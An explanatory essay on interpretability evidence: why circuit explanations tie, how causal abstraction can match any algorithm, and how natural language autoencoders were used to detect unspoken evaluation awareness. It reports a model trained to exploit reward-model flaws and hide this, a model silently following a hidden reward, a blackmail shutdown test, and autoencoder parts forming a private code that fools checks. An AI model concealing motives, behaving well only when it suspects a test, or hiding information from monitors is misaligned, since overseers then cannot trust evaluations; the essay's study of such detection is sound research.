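In the permutation networks, one explanation was more complete than its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests reliably single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two acceptable combinations.

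The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as about 536 arrangements of logical operations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that might implement them. They found 159 matches with perfect scores on interchange interventions, including at least one for each algorithm.

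When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

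Some of these explanations may be compatible. If a network contains spare parts, two circuits can both be capable of doing the task, and they conflict only if each is claimed to be the way the network does it. It is harder to reconcile two different algorithms that both match the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Their networks are far simpler than a language model, so the numbers may not carry over. But the results show that when one explanation scores perfectly on these tests, a great many others can too.

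### More questions or fewer answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the source of the earlier demonstration with a random BERT, offers a general way to describe such ties. An interpretability task has three ingredients. The queries are the questions an explanation should answer, such as what the network would output if a certain activation were zero. The admissible explanations are the candidates under consideration, such as all circuits or all linear probes. The third ingredient is a measure *D* of how far a predicted answer is from the network's real one. The error of an explanation *e* is then

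*L*(*e*) = average over queries *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer predicted by *e*)

with more important queries counting for more in the average. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error.

The paper illustrates this with a very small network. It copies an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Each candidate explanation is a circuit, which predicts what would happen if everything outside it were fixed at 0. The table shows the circuits' errors when half the inputs are 1. The last column gives equal weight to five queries: the ordinary output, and the output after setting *A* to 0, *A* to 1, *B* to 0 or *B* to 1.

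| Proposed circuit | Error on ordinary outputs | Error on all five queries |
|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| *B* alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Three circuits match the network's ordinary outputs equally well. A preference for small circuits rules out the only one that describes the whole network and leaves *A* alone and *B* alone. These two are mirror images, so no explanatory virtue that treats the two parts alike can choose between them. An intervention does better because it can rule out *B* alone. If *X* is 0 and a researcher sets *A* to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only *B* predicts 0.

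Explanations can tie for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to distinguish several accounts of the network. For example, an analyst who has only the shop classifier's labels for ordinary reviews can't tell whether it counts words or letters. The paper associates this problem mainly with probes, heat maps and autoencoders, and recommends limiting the admissible explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, as *A* and *B* could. The paper associates this mainly with circuits and other causal methods, and recommends making more queries.

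In this framework, theoretical virtues can limit the admissible explanations or set their prior probabilities, so they help most with underspecification. For example, a researcher who excludes very complicated probes is less likely to mistake a coincidence in the data for something the network represents. With overdetermination, a preference for economy can do harm, because the true explanation includes parts that look unnecessary. The paper recommends that researchers report such limits as assumptions, since a favoured explanation can win simply because few others were considered.

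The best reply to worries about ties is that researchers can add more queries. If some admissible explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can only reduce the number of explanations that do. However, in the *A* and *B* example, the researchers already knew which interventions would separate the candidates. In a large network, a backup mechanism may operate only on certain inputs, and finding an intervention that reveals it can be as hard as finding the right explanation.

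### When the tests disagree

Different measures of faithfulness can also support different conclusions. In the permutation networks, interventions had the effects that the coset account predicted, but the compact proof based on that account guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. An intervention that fails is strong evidence against an explanation, though one that succeeds may be weak evidence for it. Tight proofs provide strong evidence for an explanation, and a proof that guarantees nothing is weak evidence against it.

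Even a single measure can give different results depending on how a researcher disables a part of the network. Suppose a part has the value 5 on every input, and the network adds this to a score that would otherwise be 1. Replacing the value with zero lowers the score from 6 to 1, so by the earlier formula the part has a necessity of 0.83. Replacing it with its average, which is also 5, leaves the score unchanged, so the necessity is 0. Both results are correct, because the score depends on the part's contribution, but a contribution that never varies can't explain why the network treats some inputs differently from others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that patching results depend on the design of the experiment and that minor choices can change which circuit a method finds.

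Averaging such scores or picking the highest would be a mistake. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* concludes that no single metric is enough for every task. A researcher should decide what the explanation claims before choosing the test. If the claim is that part of the network distinguishes France from Italy, swapping that part's activations between a prompt about France and one about Italy is a more relevant test than setting them to zero. Deciding what the explanation claims does not require assuming that simple explanations are more often true.

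### What may count as a match

Interchange interventions distinguished *A* from *B*, in which each part held one variable of the explanation. In most networks, a variable is spread over many neurons, so the researcher needs a mapping from activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a mapping succeeds. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

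Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and choose a new activation that leads to the required output, so the mapping performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

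In practice, Sutter and colleagues obtained interchange scores of 100 per cent with randomly weighted language models on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A perfect interchange score is therefore almost no evidence that a model uses the algorithm if the researcher has placed no limit on the mapping.

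Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which form weighted sums of the activations. This restriction blocks the result because a linear mapping is too simple to carry out the algorithm itself. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some of it in other ways. A researcher who uses a linear mapping might therefore miss a variable that the network uses. A more flexible mapping might reveal that variable, but the researcher would also accept more false explanations. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks.

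Interchange scores can't settle how flexible the mapping should be, since a more flexible one will always score at least as well, but other experiments can help. If a type of mapping succeeds on random networks, it is too permissive. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score. This finding suggests that a mapping's simplicity carries information about what a network has learned, and it is some of the better evidence that a theoretical virtue can help identify a mechanism.

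But the choice is also partly conceptual, because a researcher has to decide what it means for a network to contain a variable. If a network contains any variable that some computation could extract from it, then even the raw text of a review contains the customer's opinion, and so does a network that only copies the text. If later layers must be able to use the variable without much further computation, fewer networks qualify. Experiments can show which variables meet each standard, but the choice of standard depends on what people want "contain" to mean in an explanation. Conceptual considerations therefore matter before testing begins, because they help make the test one that a false explanation could fail.

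### Ties that remain

If two explanations pass every test that researchers have tried but differ about some untried intervention or input, one of them is wrong about the network. Simplicity or fit with background knowledge may be a reasonable guide to which one, but running the missing test would be better.

If two explanations predict the same effect for every possible intervention, they probably don't really disagree. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. In physics, we can at least suppose that some hidden fact determines which description is right, but a neural network has no hidden parts beyond its weights and activations. Two explanations that predict the same effect for every change to these describe the same computation in different words,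 and choosing the simpler one just means choosing the more convenient description.

Another test could break most real ties, but nobody may know which test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that survive instead of picking one. Suppose the analysts at the hospital from the earlier example could not tell whether the classifier counts words or letters. Both explanations would imply that it labels short messages positive, so the hospital could act on that without knowing which was true. If the surviving explanations disagreed about short messages, the hospital would know which messages to test.

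## Can an explanation be trusted when no direct check exists?

The hospital can learn more about its classifier by sending it another message. It is harder to check the claim that a language model behaved well in a safety test because it suspected it was being tested. If the model never mentioned the suspicion, researchers can't confirm or refute the claim from its output. They can read every activation, but none is labelled as a belief. Whether the claim is true matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse with real users.

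Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has looked for such suspicions with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) score each description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

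### From an activation to English and back

The method uses three copies of a language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers that should match the activation.

Let *h* be the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the average squared distance between *h* and *R*(*z*). Researchers report the result as the share of variance recovered:

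share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ÷ average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²)

If always guessing the mean activation gives an average error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

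This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This recovers about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial way of writing.

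The warm start and the penalty make the descriptions fluent, so their fluency is no evidence that they are true. The reconstruction score is a real test, since a description of a recipe would not rebuild an activation that a legal contract produced. But it is hard to tell which claims in a description the test supports.

### Results from edited descriptions and audits

One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference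 between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The description evidently had some connection to what Claude wrote next. But adding a direction associated with mice might promote the word "mouse" whether or not Claude was planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the activation so that even numbers brought a penalty. Adding the resulting difference made odd answers more common, and did so more effectively than a random direction. However, Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment with the public version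 of the model.

Descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

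In one auditing task, the researchers already knew the right answer. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because a fictitious study in its training data listed this as something reward models prefer. An automated auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method's descriptions and less than 3 per cent without them.

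This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal something a model conceals. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had absorbed the fictitious study too. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

A hidden motive may be easier to detect than the cause of ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the original method on behaviour that nobody had planted. Three of the researchers had also worked on that method. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For thousands of such cases, they could establish by experiment whether a change to the prompt altered the behaviour.

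They then asked another language model to predict the result of each change. It predicted no better with the descriptions or with sparse autoencoder features than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted motive stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually already visible in the prompt. If so, success at the auditing task is weak evidence that the descriptions can explain why an ordinary model did something.

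### Why false claims survive

Some claims in a description are easy to check because they concern the target's input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many of these claims were false and that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a passage were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of those about a named person or thing and 24 per cent of those about a detail. For example, a description might be right that a passage concerns Korean historical records but name a source that does not appear in the passage.

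Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, because a language model that read only a description could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

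These rates may somewhat overstate the errors. A checker might mark a claim about a rabbit as unsupported because the word "rabbit" does not appear in the first line of the couplet, even though Claude's activation did represent one. But a claim that the passage quotes a sentence it doesn't contain would be wrong whatever the activation represented.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones. Removing true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Repetition was a more useful sign, since claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby activations were more likely to be true.

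An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows that the score depends little on whether the explanations are true. The paper trained two autoencoders on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One had an ordinary warm start. For the other, Claude was told to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false.

| Warm start | Variance recovered after warm start | Variance recovered at the end | Claims true of the text after warm start | Claims true of the text at the end |
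|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although over 99 per cent of its claims were false. Even with the ordinary warm start, the score had risen by the end, but fewer than one claim in ten was true. A good score is therefore almost no evidence that an individual claim is true. The second autoencoder may have done well partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the part of a description about the last word matters most to reconstruction. Training does remove some useless text. When every summary in a warm start ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps, probably because it used some of the limited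 space without helping the reconstructor.

False claims can also help the reconstructor. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained autoencoders on invented stories whose facts were all known. In every ordinary run, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, as if two people had agreed that "red" would mean "large". Correcting the false wording would have made the reconstruction worse. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions, the share of coded claims that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims continued to matter.

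Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which barely reduced the score. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact words or their order, but weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, because a false statement remains false when paraphrased or translated. An independent reconstructor is a better check.

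Dingeto also changed single claims in descriptions from one of Anthropic's released autoencoders. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

The scoring rule can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which point up, down, left and right and have length 1. If the reconstructor must also give an answer of length 1, its lowest possible expected error is

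2 − 2 × (length of the average of the remaining possibilities)

With no description, the four directions average to zero, so the error is 2. A true statement that the activation is horizontal eliminates half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

It is uncertain whether better reconstruction causes more false claims. In three open models, Lek and colleagues found that an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96, but two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. They also tried a scoring rule that rewards information about the whole range of possible activations. It kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, which suggests that the two can be at least partly separated.

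### Identifying a state and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more basic than invented details. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterises it by describing what it does. A reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. Someone could then replace the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

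The experiment with removed claims does not answer this objection. It showed that true claims about the input text help to identify an activation, but it did not test any claims about what the activation does.

The edited descriptions are a better reply. Changing a reward to a penalty altered Claude's choice of numbers in the expected direction, which is evidence that the state affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from observing Claude's behaviour after an intervention, and that a wrong description could have had just as high a reconstruction score. They are right. The descriptions can sometimes be tested, but the score cannot replace the test.

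A related experiment supports the distinction between rebuilding a state and capturing its role. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained small modules to edit a model's activations so that it would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. Some modules learned to match the activations that the changed prompt would have produced, and others learned to match the resulting output probabilities. In a DeepSeek model, the modules trained on activations matched them more closely but closed only 20.4 per cent of the gap in output probabilities, while the others closed 47.8 per cent. The experiment did not use natural language autoencoders, but it shows that an edit can match an activation more closely and still reproduce its effects less well.

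In practice, the descriptions seldom state a role. Karvonen and colleagues looked at cases where experiments had shown that a feature of the prompt caused a behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Readers may infer the causal link themselves, but neither the verbalizer's training nor the score supports that inference.

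### Does Claude suspect a test?

The hardest case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether Claude will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but a description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

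To measure this systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of Claude's responses and obtained a description at each. They counted a transcript if a language model judged that at least one description showed awareness of a test. The researchers agreed with the language model on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. The method counted two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, or 4 per cent, so they treated 5 per cent as roughly the level of noise. The rate exceeded this on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Claude never mentioned being tested. It was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems, 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions, and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

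Because they had no record of what Claude believed, the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. They made three comparisons:

- Evaluations produced higher rates than real use.
- Adding a direction associated with being tested to Claude's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

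The measure changed as predicted each time, even when Claude said almost nothing about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect awareness that a model does not express. They do not claim that the figures are calibrated, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

The share of transcripts with at least one mention of a test depends heavily on how many positions the researchers sample. If 0.6 per cent of descriptions mentioned a test, each independently, about 26 per cent of transcripts would have at least one mention among 50 descriptions, and about 95 per cent would among 500. The share is therefore useful mainly for comparing conditions in which the researchers sample the same number of positions.

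The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Claude openly said it suspected a test. This is partly because fifty positions are a small sample of a response thousands of words long, but even descriptions taken right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it.

Asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had overlooked, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbalizer is less prone to these problems because it receives only one activation and no question to guide it. They concede that a verbalizer, as a full language model, could infer more than the activation contains.

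### What the indirect evidence supports

Šekrst and Geld accept that the three comparisons reveal a state that differs between tests and real use, but they deny that this makes it a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) would respond in the same way.

Details of the measurements strengthen this objection. The grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a benchmark but does not attribute any suspicion to Claude. Claude could recognise the format without believing it was being tested. The two programming transcripts that the method counted were both conversations about designing evaluations, so testing was the topic whether or not Claude suspected anything. The second comparison is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers obtained the direction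 they added by comparing prompts with and without a statement that Claude was being tested. If the verbalizer mentions testing after they add this information to an activation, that shows it can read such information, but not what the information meant to Claude in an ordinary transcript.

Suppose a researcher initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to a real suspicion, 0.4 to mere recognition of a format, and 0.2 to the verbalizer inventing its references to tests. Results like these might have a probability of 0.9 under either of the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under the third. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.03. The results nearly rule out invention but leave the other two hypotheses equally likely.

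To separate suspicion of a test from recognition of a test's format, researchers need situations where one can occur without the other. A real user might paste in a benchmark question while revising for an exam, and a disguised test might look like an ordinary request. A measure of suspicion should be low in the first case and high in the second if Claude sees through the disguise. Researchers can also test how suspicion affects behavior. If Claude avoids blackmail partly because it suspects a test, weakening the suspicion should make blackmail more likely, while weakening only its recognition of the format should not.

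Šekrst and Geld propose a check of this kind. A researcher edits the clause that describes the state's role and passes both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support the clause. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited clause predicts. For the blackmail test, the researcher might change "a constructed scenario" to "a real emergency" and use an unrelated edit of similar size as a control.

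Such a check would still be imperfect. Edits redirected the rhyme only about half the time, so a failure would be weak evidence against a description. A success could come from a route that the model does not normally use, as in the disputed experiments on single directions in GPT-2. But Šekrst and Geld go slightly too far when they say that independent verification is unavailable in the cases where people most need it. Researchers cannot look up what Claude believed, but they can test what a claim about its beliefs implies for its behaviour.

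The method's record on similar questions with known answers also provides indirect evidence. Karvonen and colleagues recommend relying on this record when no other method can check the output. Their results give little reason for confidence so far, because the descriptions did not help to predict what would change a model's behaviour. The auditing task is more encouraging, but it involved only one model with a planted motive.

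Strong evidence supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 has internal states that distinguish many evaluations from ordinary use. It is reasonable to suspect that these states sometimes amount to a suspicion of being tested, partly because recent models sometimes openly say they suspect it. The evidence is not enough to say how often Claude has this suspicion, or to conclude that it changed Claude's behaviour in a particular transcript.

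### From exploration to a safety audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims. Anthropic's announcement says its researchers try to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. In the original case studies, they did this by inspecting training data, intervening on activations or tracing connections between features.

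For exploration, a low standard of evidence is enough. If a hypothesis has a one-in-ten chance of being right, takes a day to check and would save 30 days if true, checking it saves two days on average. The many false details in the descriptions matter little because checking the hypothesis will expose them. But the descriptions may add less than they seem to. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in four of the original case studies to two older Claude models without revealing the cause. Each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. When good guesses are this easy to get, the main difficulty is deciding which is right.

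A safety audit may lead to a decision about releasing a model, so an error can be much more costly. Šekrst and Geld set three conditions for using a description as evidence:

- **Independence.** The check must be able to refute the description, and the verbalizer's training must not have adapted to it. The reconstructor that trained alongside the verbalizer fails this condition.
- **Reference.** A report should separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that says what the state does, because the score supports only the first.
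- **Stakes.** The evidence required should rise with the cost of a mistake. In an audit, a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention test before it goes on record.

They also want reports to include the rate of false claims about the input, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for uncheckable claims. Publishing the rate is a good idea, but it is not clearly a minimum. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was 36 per cent for themes and 76 per cent for details, and nobody knows whether a claim about suspicion is more like a claim about a theme, a claim about a detail, or neither.

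The evidence required in an audit also depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that repeating a test more realistically takes one week, and that releasing a dangerous model would do as much harm as losing 100 weeks of work. If the new test would reliably expose the danger, it is worth running if the chance that the first test missed a dangerous model is above 1 per cent. A few descriptions that mention a constructed scenario could easily justify running it, even if nobody has shown that these descriptions reveal a belief.

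Treating the absence of such descriptions as reassurance requires far more evidence. In the auditing task, the descriptions led auditors to the hidden motive at most 15 per cent of the time. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a motive, and an auditor with a 15 per cent success rate never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model is hiding a motive falls only to about 8.6 per cent.

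| Use of the descriptions | Cost of a mistake | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate next | Some wasted time | A recurring theme |
| Comparing two versions of a test for realism | A less realistic test | A clear difference under the same sampling |
| Deciding to repeat a safety test | Some extra work | A modest chance that the model suspected the first one |
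| Recording that suspicion changed the model's behaviour | A false account of the model's safety | An intervention that changes the behaviour as predicted, with a control |
| Treating silence as a sign that the model suspected nothing | Releasing a dangerous model | A high detection rate on similar models with known suspicions |

These distinctions affect current audits. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking", and that methods for inspecting activations are becoming more urgent as models do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from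 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a particular choice. In total, 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

A judge's view that awareness is connected to a choice is still an explanation, and it could be convincing but wrong. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Someone deciding whether to rely on the audit needs that estimate more than the 43 per cent figure, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not make the test misleading if the model would have behaved the same way without it.
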